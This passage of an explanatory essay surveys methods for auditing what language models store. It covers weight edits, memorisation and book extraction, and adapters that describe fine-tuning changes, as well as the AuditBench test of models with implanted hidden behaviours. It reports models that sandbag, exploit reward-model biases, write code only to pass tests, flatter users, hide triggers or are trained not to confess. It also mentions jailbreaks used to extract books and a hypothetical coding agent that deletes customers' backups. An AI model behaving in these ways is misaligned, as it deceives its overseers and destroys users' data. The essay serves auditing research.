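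Human inspection gave a similar result. One of the researchers examined 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features without knowing which were which, using the ten texts that most activated each one, and found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons and 35 of the autoencoder features. Geva and colleagues had earlier reported a much more encouraging result, with at least one pattern for every neuron they examined, although part of the difference may come from their more lenient test and different model.

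Intervening at a fact's address should also change the fact. One of the tests is to change a single attribute, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. Interventions on neurons left the other attributes unchanged about 95 per cent of the time, but made the intended change only about 1 per cent of the time. Interventions on the autoencoder's features made it even less often. ROME and MEMIT avoid this problem by changing a layer's response to a whole pattern of activity, which no single neuron or feature has to represent.

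The methods also produce different lists of what the same layer stores. Ye and colleagues matched each neuron's value vector with the most similar vector in a transcoder. Only 5.7 per cent of neurons had a close match, and 41 per cent had nothing similar. The transcoder may have separated features that the neurons combine, or it may contain features that the layer does not use. Their analysis could not determine which, so auditors have no agreed list to work from.

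### What an auditor would gain

If the address view were right, an auditor could check what a model knows about a named customer without relying on its answers. They would compute the key for the customer's name, multiply it by the weights of the relevant layers, and decode the result. After a request to delete the customer's data, they could repeat the procedure to check whether the entry was gone. They could also compare two versions of a model and list the entries that had changed.

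For a single ROME edit, part of this is already possible in principle. In the worked example, W′ − W has the rows (−2, 1.5) and (−0.6, 0.45). Both are multiples of (1, −0.75), and multiplying that vector by C gives (1, 0), which is k₁. An auditor who has both versions of the matrix and the C that the editor used can therefore recover the edited fact's key, up to scale, and compare it with the keys of likely subjects. Meng and colleagues warn in their MEMIT paper that someone could insert false information into a model, and this method would be useful against that misuse. Ordinary training leaves no such clean trace, because it adds up many changes across all the layers.

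Reading a stored fact from the weights is harder than overwriting it. ROME searches for a vector that produces the new answer without decoding the old one, so its success does not give an auditor a way to read the old answer. The auditor must also know which subject to look up, because the key comes from the subject's name. The weights contain no list of names, so an auditor would miss an entry about a person nobody thought to check.

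The edits also cover only one form of knowledge, a subject linked to an object by a relation. Meng and colleagues state that MEMIT does not handle procedural knowledge or reasoning about time. In the case of the missing backup, an auditor could use such methods to look for what the agent had stored about the customer. But the agent's tendency to delete files when disk space runs short is a procedure, and neither ROME nor MEMIT provides a key for looking it up.

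## The view that experience is spread through the weights and recalled only by a cue

On this view, the coding agent's habit of deleting backups has no separate location in the weights for an auditor to find. Training adds the changes from every example to the same matrices, so the habit, the customer's name and much unrelated material all depend on the same numbers. The auditor can instead supply a cue and see what the model returns, much as Hopfield's network returned a whole pattern from a damaged copy. The evidence that cues retrieve stored text is very strong, and some of it concerns exercises used to train a model. It is harder to establish how thoroughly different items share weights in a large model, and most of the evidence on this comes from small networks.

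### More features than neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built very small networks to find out when several features have to share the same neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a mention of a particular person. The network compresses a list of features x into a smaller number of neurons h, and then tries to reconstruct the list:

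h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is an adjustable offset. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, counting errors in more important features more heavily.

The simplest case has two features and one neuron. If W = (1, −1), the first feature pushes the neuron up and the second pushes it down. With b = 0, the network gives these results:

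| Features present | Neuron | Wᵀh | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only: (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Second only: (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Both: (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

One neuron can therefore represent two features, as long as they rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for any representation with more features than dimensions.

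They also trained a network with five features and two neurons. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the others. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so each active feature also produces a false signal of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) for each of its neighbours. A negative offset can remove this signal, but it also weakens the true one. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes such interference as distortion traded for capacity. Larger networks have room for far more features, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

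Superposition in the neurons also affects the weights. In the two-feature example, if a later layer reads the single neuron through one weight, changing that weight changes the layer's response to both features.

Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Even if all of it does, it counts against neurons as addresses more than against addresses in general. A feature in the pentagon has no neuron to itself, but it still has a direction, and someone who knew that direction could measure the feature along it. ROME depends on something similar when it computes a key for the Space Needle from the activations of thousands of neurons. The experimenters know every feature in the toy network because they made the data, but nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. A prompt works without such a list because the model computes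 the relevant pattern of activity from the text.

### How much the weights can hold

If items share weights, an auditor can still ask how much the weights hold in total. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this for facts. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun, and wrote biographies from varied sentence templates. Since they drew the facts at random, they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. The number of possible combinations for one person is

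2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁴,

and the base-2 logarithm of this number is 47.6, so each person's facts amount to 47.6 bits, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters (weights). They scored only the words that identified people or stated facts, because predicting a stock phrase such as "was born on" is not knowledge about anyone. From the errors on those words, they calculated the minimum number of bits that the weights must contain.

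Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, largely regardless of their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the figure fell to about 1 bit. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 2 bits per parameter gives 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. That is enough to store the facts, excluding names, about 294 million of these invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that it exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Under less ideal conditions, when seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models stored only about a twentieth as much about the useful facts, even though each of those facts still appeared 100 times.

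Some of these results count against the view that facts are stored at specific locations in the feed-forward layers. After 1,000 encounters with each fact, removing those layers left the number of bits stored per parameter unchanged, so attention layers can store facts too. After 100 encounters, removing them reduced the number by more than a third. Rounding each weight to 8 bits also barely reduced it, which means that the models used about a quarter of the theoretical maximum. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that knowledge must be packed compactly across all the layers. But dense storage does not prove that items overlap, since a full hard disk is denser still and each file on it has an address.

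Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured more broadly how much information about the training data a model's weights hold. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. No general rule helps to predict random strings, so if the trained model makes it possible to encode one in fewer than 704 bits, the saving must come from information about that string in the weights. The total saving grew with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 35,700 complete strings.

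The experiments behind the figures of 2 and 3.6 bits count different things, so the same model could match both. Allen-Zhu and Li, who reported the earlier figure of 2, count only facts, which their models had to pick out from varied wordings and attach to the right name. Whatever the weights hold about sentence structure uses capacity but does not add to their total. Morris and colleagues, who reported 3.6, count everything the weights retain about arbitrary sequences, in a setting where there is nothing else to learn. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) nevertheless presents 3.6 as a refinement of 2 and combines them into a range of 2 to 4 bits. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, also warn against treating 3.6 as a general fact about language models, since it comes from small models trained under very specific conditions.

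The figure is still a rough guide to how little of its training a model can keep. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token. Models they trained on real text memorised individual samples until their capacity was full, then increasingly replaced those details with general patterns. An auditor therefore cannot recover most individual training examples in full, whatever cue they try.

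### Extraction as associative recall

To test whether a model has memorised a passage, researchers give it the beginning and compare its continuation with the original. The beginning is the cue for recalling the rest, like Hopfield's fragment "& Wannier, (1941)". A common version uses 50 tokens as the cue and requires the next 50 to match exactly. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that such recall is more frequent with larger models, longer cues and passages repeated more often in the training data.

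In the traditional test, the model always outputs its most probable next token, so a passage either comes back or doesn't. In everyday use, software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Probabilistic extraction measures how likely the passage is to come back under those conditions. The probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated on the assumption that everything before it was correct:

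p = P(t₁ | cue) × P(t₂ | cue, t₁) × … × P(t₅₀ | cue, t₁, …, t₄₉)

If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9, then p = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, and the passage will appear about once in 194 attempts. A 100-token passage would appear about once in 38,000. Running the model once on the complete passage gives every probability in the product, so p can be calculated without repeated attempts.

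The traditional test, by contrast, would recover this passage every time, because a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the most probable one. If instead 49 of the tokens are certain and the other has a probability of 0.4, while a wrong token in the same position has 0.6, the traditional test will never recover the passage, but random drawing will produce it in 40 per cent of attempts. Anyone who reports that a passage is or isn't extractable therefore needs to specify how the software chose the tokens.

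The form of the cue matters too. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a model trained on a single fixed biography of each person can memorise it word for word yet be almost unable to use the facts in other tasks, such as answering a question about someone's birthday. An auditor who questioned such a model would wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing, although the opening words of a biography might prompt it to reproduce the whole text.

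Morris and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that a correct output may not come from memory. A model can complete a sum it has never seen, and a sufficiently contrived prompt can make it output almost any string. When they trained models on a large enough set of text without duplicates, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen. Extraction is therefore good evidence of memory only if the same procedure fails on text not in the training data.

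### Whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran such controls in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 200 books on 14 models with downloadable weights. They moved a 100-token window along each book in steps of ten characters. For each window, they used the first half as the cue and computed the probability that the model would produce the second half. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires a geometric average of about 87 per cent per token.

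One control used books published in 2025, after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing in them came close to the threshold. None of about 62,000 passages in one novel reached even 10⁻¹³ per cent. Fluent guessing therefore cannot explain the successes on older books.

The results varied widely, even between models trained on the same collection of nearly 200,000 books, Books3. The table shows the share of each book contained in passages with at least the stated probability.

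| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

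Llama 3.1 70B may have memorised only about 0.6 per cent of the passages in Books3, but that share includes practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. An average over the dataset would not show that the model had memorised nearly a whole book.

Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to regenerate an entire book, *Harry Potter*, from the first few words of its opening chapter, without a new cue for each passage. Lemley and Cooper put the match with the original at 99.2 per cent. Many of the differences were American spellings. The copy in Books3 is the British edition, so the model had probably learned from other copies as well.

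Cooper and colleagues recovered more of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from the same model when they lengthened the cue from 25 to 800 tokens, although some long stretches never appeared. Those stretches may be absent from the weights, or the researchers may not have found the right cue. Lemley and Cooper also report that newer methods, which accept near-verbatim copies, find memorised text that exact matching misses. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper and two other researchers described extracting books from commercial systems. They had to use jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards) for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3.

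### Whether the weights "store" a text

In copyright lawsuits, courts have had to decide whether a model contains the texts it can reproduce. In November 2025, a court in Munich ruled that ChatGPT's model incorporated copies of song lyrics, a decision under appeal. The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Technology companies tend to describe the weights as holding only "statistical correlations", while authors describe models as copying machines.

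Lemley, a law professor, and Cooper, a computer scientist, think "store" is the correct word if it means that the weights encode information about a text. They agree that a model does not keep separate copies as a database does, and that even its developers usually cannot point to the weights that hold a particular text. They attribute memorisation to training that has made one sequence of words far more probable than the alternatives. Training compresses the texts, leaving some almost intact and only general patterns from others.

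Adi Haviv and colleagues object that extraction depends too much on the prompt and on prior knowledge to show what is in the weights. They compare it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, which contains some information but yields a recognisable image only after a separate system interprets it. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, because the model being examined generates the text itself. In their view, the memory exists whether or not a prompt makes it visible.

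The reply is convincing for *Harry Potter*, because a few opening words cannot contain a 304-page book. It is weaker when the cue is long or when someone has optimised it to produce a particular output, since the cue may then supply much of the content. Comparing how much information the cue and the output contain would often show whether the content came from the cue or the weights.

Lemley and Cooper expect courts to decide that a model contains a copy only if extracting the text is straightforward. That test may suit copyright law, but an auditor also needs to know about information that is hard to extract. A customer's password in the weights is a risk even if retrieving it takes an unusual prompt.

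### Recovering what a model practised

Developers first train a model on general text, including books, and later on exercises that teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tried to recover these exercises. Their cue was just the special markers that show a chat model where a user's message begins, which developers usually introduce only at this later stage. Given this cue, a model tends to write a question of the kind it trained on, followed by an answer.

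Barbero and colleagues generated a million samples in this way from OLMo 2 13B, a model with published training data, and searched its 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each. They compared texts with an embedding model, which converts each text into a vector so that the vectors of texts with similar meanings have a high dot product. They treated a score of 0.95 or more as memorisation. One sample asked for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 and gave five possible answers. A training example asked the same question, with the same correct answer (5184) but four different wrong ones. The embedding score was 0.986, but a measure that counts changed characters gave only 0.699. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching would have undercounted the extractable data at least tenfold.

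This looser criterion also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Samples generated with the marker for the user's turn had an average similarity of 0.892 to their closest training example, and samples generated without it still averaged 0.857. Mathematics exercises resemble one another, so a high score may mean that the model learned a type of problem rather than memorized one example. Comparing the samples with a similar set of exercises that the model was not trained on would help to distinguish the two.

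To test whether the extracted material was useful, Barbero and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples, filtered by another model, and compared it with one fine-tuned on the original data. The model trained on extracted examples scored higher on a test of school mathematics, with 78.5 per cent against 73.8. It scored lower on harder problems, with 17.1 against 20.8, and on following instructions, with 50.3 against 66.2. The extracted examples had therefore preserved much of what the original exercises taught, even where individual details were wrong.

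Barbero and colleagues also recovered exercises from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, reproduced some of its practice questions word for word. This is surprising because the training rewards good answers and does not directly reward reproducing questions. The probability that the model would generate some questions rose from 10⁻¹¹ before reinforcement learning to 10⁻⁵ after it. In 100,000 samples, such a question would appear once on average after training, but would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing before it. The researchers do not know what causes the increase.

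After each question, the model wrote its reasoning and then an answer. The reasoning cannot be a copy from the dataset, which contains only questions and answers. The many attempts the model made at these problems while training shaped its weights, but the reasoning it writes later may be a new attempt. An auditor can therefore learn from these samples which problems the model practised, but not how it tried to solve them during training or which attempts earned a reward.

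### What a cue cannot bring back

The marker for a user's turn comes closer than any other cue to letting an auditor browse what the model has stored, because it brings up exercises that nobody thought to ask about. But the samples favour text to which the model assigns high probability. Barbero and colleagues found that some examples were much easier to recover than others, especially those with many similar examples elsewhere in the training data. A rare session is less likely to appear, though it may be the one that matters to an audit. The method also requires control over the markers, which users of closed models normally lack but an auditor working with the developer could have.

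Extraction returns text without a record of where it came from. Cooper and colleagues tested *We Were Eight Years in Power* on Phi 4, a model not trained on whole copyrighted books, and still extracted a few passages. These were well-known quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama, which probably appeared elsewhere in its training data. A match with a document therefore does not prove that the model trained on that document, and tests of whether a particular text was in the training data have their own problems.

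A cue can recover dates and names only if they were in the training text, and even then they may be wrong. Suppose the coding agent's monthly fine-tuning data included a session in which it deleted a backup. The right cue might recover something very like that session. But if the details changed as the wrong answers did in the arithmetic question, the recovered text could name a different customer, file or day, and nothing in it would show which details were accurate. A cue could recover only what the weights stored from training on the session, because the deletion itself did not change them.

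## The view that an auditor can read a whole weight change without locating anything

Each month's fine-tuning of the coding agent produces a weight difference that combines everything the training changed. An auditor who could translate the whole difference into words would not have to find the numbers behind the habit of deleting backups, or think of a cue that triggers it. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to do this translation. Other researchers compare the outputs or activations of the old and new models, and in November 2026 several preprints tested whether a language model can work directly from the raw numbers.

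### Questions about a weight difference

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as taking a language model M, a fine-tuned version M′ and a question about how the two differ, and answering correctly, with both question and answer in ordinary language. A method that could answer any such question would amount to a complete understanding of the change.

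Researchers can check whether the method's answers are right, which is unusual in this field because normally nobody knows the true interpretation of a network. They can choose the answer first, train a model to fit it, and see whether the method recovers it. The task also doesn't require the fine-tuning data, which may be secret or too large to read.

### Diff Interpretation Tuning

The method that Goel and colleagues propose, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), makes the fine-tuned model describe its own change. Their reasoning is that a model already uses what its weights have learned whenever it writes, so a small further adjustment may be enough for it to put that into words. The method has five steps:

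1. Fix a question q, such as "What topic have you been trained on?", and choose a correct answer y, such as "Harry Potter".
2. Instruct an ordinary language model to play a fan of Harry Potter, and collect its replies to a range of prompts.
3. Fine-tune the base model M on those replies. The resulting weight difference has a known label.
4. Repeat this for thousands of topics, to get models M₁, M₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, …
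5. Train one more adapter, the DIT adapter, by adding it to each of these models in turn and asking q. Only the DIT adapter's weights change.

In the last step, training minimises the average loss over the n models,

loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(token t of yᵢ | q, earlier tokens of yᵢ),

where P is the probability given by Mᵢ with the DIT adapter added. If the two words of "Harry Potter" get probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, that model contributes 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80 to the sum. Memorising an answer does not help, since the question stays the same while the correct answer changes. The adapter can do well on all the models only if its output depends on what distinguishes them, which is their weight differences. An auditor can then add it to a new fine-tuned version of M and ask the same question.

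It is less clear that the adapter reads weights. Inside a layer with input x, the combined model computes

W₀x + Δᵢx + BAx,

where W₀ is the base matrix, Δᵢ the fine-tuning change, and BA the DIT adapter. The last term does not contain Δᵢ. As Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), the adapter can use only the information in x, so the fine-tuning affects it only through the activations that earlier layers pass on. Goel and colleagues themselves leave open whether DIT interprets weights or activations.

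### Hidden topics and news headlines

In the first test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 small adapters, each making the model bring up one topic, such as American professional basketball, only when the user's message opens with a particular code. They trained the DIT adapter on 4,660 of these and kept the other 100 for testing. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic.

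On Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, DIT scored 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned model directly and 1.38 for putting 20 varied questions to it and having another model guess the topic from the replies. DIT did about as well as those 20 questions do when each one opens with the correct trigger code, which a real auditor would not know. DIT still scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random position, a kind of trigger it had not been trained on.

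The second test concerned knowledge. For each of 8,860 invented headlines, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, Goel and colleagues generated 100 different news stories and fine-tuned a model on them. The headline itself never appeared in the stories. A second DIT adapter, trained on 8,760 of these changes, had to recover the headline for the remaining 100. The table shows how each adapter did on its own task and on the other one:

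| Method | Qwen3-4B, topics | Qwen3-4B, headlines | Gemma3-4B, topics | Gemma3-4B, headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| Direct question, no adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Each adapter is almost useless on kinds of change it was not trained on. This seriously limits the adapters' use in an audit, because the auditor of the coding agent does not know in advance what kind of change to expect. Goel and colleagues blame the small and uniform training set, and suggest that larger and more varied ones would help.

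DIT also failed to identify triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to name the three-digit code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 test cases right on any of five models. They suggest that a model can reveal a hidden behaviour by producing a version of it, but that naming the trigger requires running the model's trigger detector backwards, which may be as hard as recovering a password from its scrambled form. DIT might therefore get the coding agent to report that it deletes backups, but not that it does so when disk space runs short.

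### Training on more kinds of change

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested whether variety and scale solve the transfer problem. They trained their main adapter on about 600 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. The implanted behaviours included odd habits, harmful roles, rules of thumb such as always choosing the cheapest home, and errors that appear only in certain tasks. They then trained the adapter on comparisons between accurate and inaccurate reports, to make invented confessions less likely.

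The adapter worked on some models quite unlike those in its training. Nine of them answered harmful requests written in cipher but behaved normally in plain text. A separate program condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, one of which described the behaviour correctly in 57.8 per cent of runs. The reports said the models would comply with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the cipher's name appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to write.

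Another model had learned to exploit 52 biases in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. With the adapter, its answers to 100 questions disclosed 16 of these behaviors, compared with two without the adapter. None of the answers disclosed the aim behind all of them, which was to please the reward model, so an auditor could find individual behaviors and still miss their shared aim.

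Shenoy and colleagues found that model size mattered most. In tests on the Qwen3 family, accuracy on new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 37.7 per cent with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 per cent with 14 billion. Without the adapter, accuracy stayed below 10 per cent at every size.

They also tested whether an adapter could get a model to report a behaviour that was already in the base model, where there is no weight difference to read. With the adapter, the model reported two such behaviours 8 and 10 per cent of the time, compared with 22 and 26 per cent when fine-tuning introduced them after the adapter's training. Without an adapter, the model never reported them. These adapters therefore seem to elicit what a model is disposed to do, whether or not the behaviour is new. An auditor may welcome that, but cannot assume that every reported behaviour came from the latest fine-tuning data.

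False reports remain a problem. For two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33.0 per cent of the adapter's answers described such behaviour, but so did 15.8 per cent of its answers about models with different hidden faults. A single report of a fault is therefore weak evidence, and an auditor would need to compare the rate of such reports with the rate for models known not to have the fault.

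All these experiments use deliberately implanted behaviours, whereas the coding agent's habit would be a side effect of training on successful sessions. Yoshida and colleagues addressed this objection with 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published, often for unrelated purposes. They gave each model and its base version 1,523 harmful requests and had a language model score every reply from 1 to 5 for compliance. If the average for one category of request rises from 1.9 to 2.4, for example, the change is +0.5, and the training label records that fine-tuning made the model riskier in that category.

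They also redesigned the adapter to take the fine-tuning change as a separate input. Leaving out a normalisation step, each layer computes

W₀x + B[A₁(W₀x); A₂(Δᵢx)],

where the semicolon joins two vectors end to end. The output of the fine-tuning change, Δᵢx, now passes through its own matrix instead of just being added to the rest. This version generally did better than the standard one, including on models and safety categories absent from its training. Even so, the verdict of "safer" or "riskier" depended mainly on what the base weights produced in the late feed-forward layers. The labels also cover only compliance with harmful requests, so such an adapter has had no training in reporting a habit like deleting backups.

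Labelled fine-tunes are expensive to make in large numbers. *WaXup* (2026) proposes making more training examples by averaging the weights of existing fine-tunes, without further fine-tuning.

### Comparing outputs and activations

An auditor who can run both versions of a model may not need a trained adapter. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores, called logits, that the two versions give to every possible next token. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

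Δᵥ(x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model.

They run both versions on ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each position they list the K tokens with the largest increases, then count how often each token appears in these lists. Suppose K is 2 and the lists at three positions are {cake, oven}, {cake, blue} and {cake, oven}. "Cake" appears three times, "oven" twice and "blue" once, so the method reports "cake" and "oven". A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may favour "cake" slightly even in a text about football, though not enough to output the word.

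If the fine-tuning covered several subjects, a single list would mix their tokens together. Kocher and colleagues therefore also use non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens whose scores rise in the same contexts. On a model trained on false claims about both cake baking and comments in computer code, it produced one group of baking words in English and Chinese, another about coding, and a third almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which reflected the headings of the training documents.

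An earlier method, by Julian Minder and colleagues, runs the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated text, averages the difference between their activations, and converts this average into tokens. Adding the average to the fine-tuned model's activations as it writes can push its output towards the subject of its fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues warned that narrow fine-tuning leaves such a strong trace that models trained this way are unrealistically easy to audit. Their method works less well when the fine-tuning data also contain ordinary text.

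This is a fair objection to any result from narrow fine-tunes, including those used to test DIT. Kocher and colleagues responded by diluting the fine-tuning data with up to twice as much ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every level of dilution, and GPT-5, acting as an investigating agent, came closer to the true subject when it had those tokens. In models with implanted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

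Diff Mining needs only the output scores, so an outside auditor could use it without receiving any weights. But it produces a list of words rather than a description of behaviour. If "backup" ranked first for the coding agent, the auditor would know to look into backups, but not whether the agent had learned to delete or protect them, or which sessions were responsible.

Other methods directly describe activations in words. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) describes two from 2024. SelfIE inserts an activation into a prompt that asks the model to explain it, without extra training. LatentQA fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations inserted in this way, and "activation oracles" are a later version of LatentQA. These methods describe what the model is processing at one point in one text, so an auditor still has to choose texts where the behaviour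 affects the activations.

### AuditBench

Each of these methods worked in tests that its inventors designed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a shared test of 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. The models were given 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and presenting code written only to pass its tests as a full solution. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of implanting it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

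The first way of implanting a behaviour used 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second used 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models readily disclosed the behaviour, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated system to draw out confessions and had another model rewrite them to reveal nothing. They then trained some models on the rewritten answers and on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. They trained others with KTO, a method that uses both good and bad examples, with the original confessions as the bad ones. KTO made the models more secretive.

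The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questioned each model, used whatever tool it had, and finished with ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any of the ten described the behaviour. These are the average success rates for some of the tools:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
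| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use cues and read neither weights nor activations. One has the model write the user's next message, which is close to how Barbero and colleagues recovered training exercises. It was especially good at exposing models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, because those models wrote messages from users who claimed to work there. The helper model supplied many varied prompts, which the agent seldom produced on its own. Without the helper, the agent never used raw text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

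Tools that inspect activations helped only with some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent among models that learned from documents and had no KTO training. They made no clear difference for models taught from conversations, and lowered the success rate by more than three percentage points for both kinds of KTO-trained model. Activation oracles were among the better tools. In one group of models sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 14 out of 16.

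How a model was trained affected audit success more than most of the tools did. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2 per cent on models that learned from conversations and had KTO training. On the latter models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. One likely reason is that documents describe the behaviour in words the model can later repeat, whereas conversations only show it. The coding agent learns from recorded sessions, so in this respect it resembles the models that were harder to audit, although nobody has trained it to keep secrets.

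Useful evidence did not always lead to a correct answer. For the models that wrote code to satisfy tests, one tool reported features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on those faults.

Shenoy and colleagues gave the same agent their introspection adapter, and the agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time. They report 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best one that inspects a model's internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for their best tool, which would cut the adapter's lead to one point. The adapter gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, including many trained not to confess. On this evidence, self-description is useful for auditing but has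 no clear advantage over a well-organised set of prompts.

### Giving a language model the raw numbers

All the adapters need labelled fine-tunes of the same base model. A model that could read any network's weights as text would not. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to use a small transformer's weights to work out what that transformer would compute. Its accuracy plateaued at 45 per cent because it relied on a shortcut in the input and did not use the weight matrices. After the calculation was broken into steps, accuracy reached 99.0 per cent on transformers the model had not seen. This tested simulation, which is quite different from finding a hidden behaviour.

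In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do some of this without special training. From printed weights alone, it named the games that four small networks had learned to play, but it could not tell which of two versions of a 270-million-weight language model had learned to agree with its users. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and new networks. Claude named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts. When it also had a programming tool and the model's vocabulary, it picked the overly agreeable language model in six out of six. In small transformers, it found the attention component that copies repeated patterns in all 15 attempts.

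In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) set a task closer to an audit. They trained networks with 433 weights to decide whether a radiotherapy planning request needs a physicist's attention, and planted flaws in 18 of them through the training data. Claude Opus 5.5 received the clinical rules and the weights, but no tools. It named the broken rule in 16 of the 18, including all 15 in which the network ignored a rule or applied a shifted threshold, but only one of the three with hidden triggers. For the shifted thresholds, it used individual weights to calculate the point at which a neuron switches on.

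Claude had more trouble with healthy networks. It cleared two of five without being forced to answer, and wrongly reported a fault in another after time ran out. Testing every network on about 400,000 requests separated the flawed from the healthy in under half a second. Simple statistics on the weights also revealed every ignored rule and shifted threshold, although Nusrat and Nusrat chose those statistics knowing which flaws they had planted.

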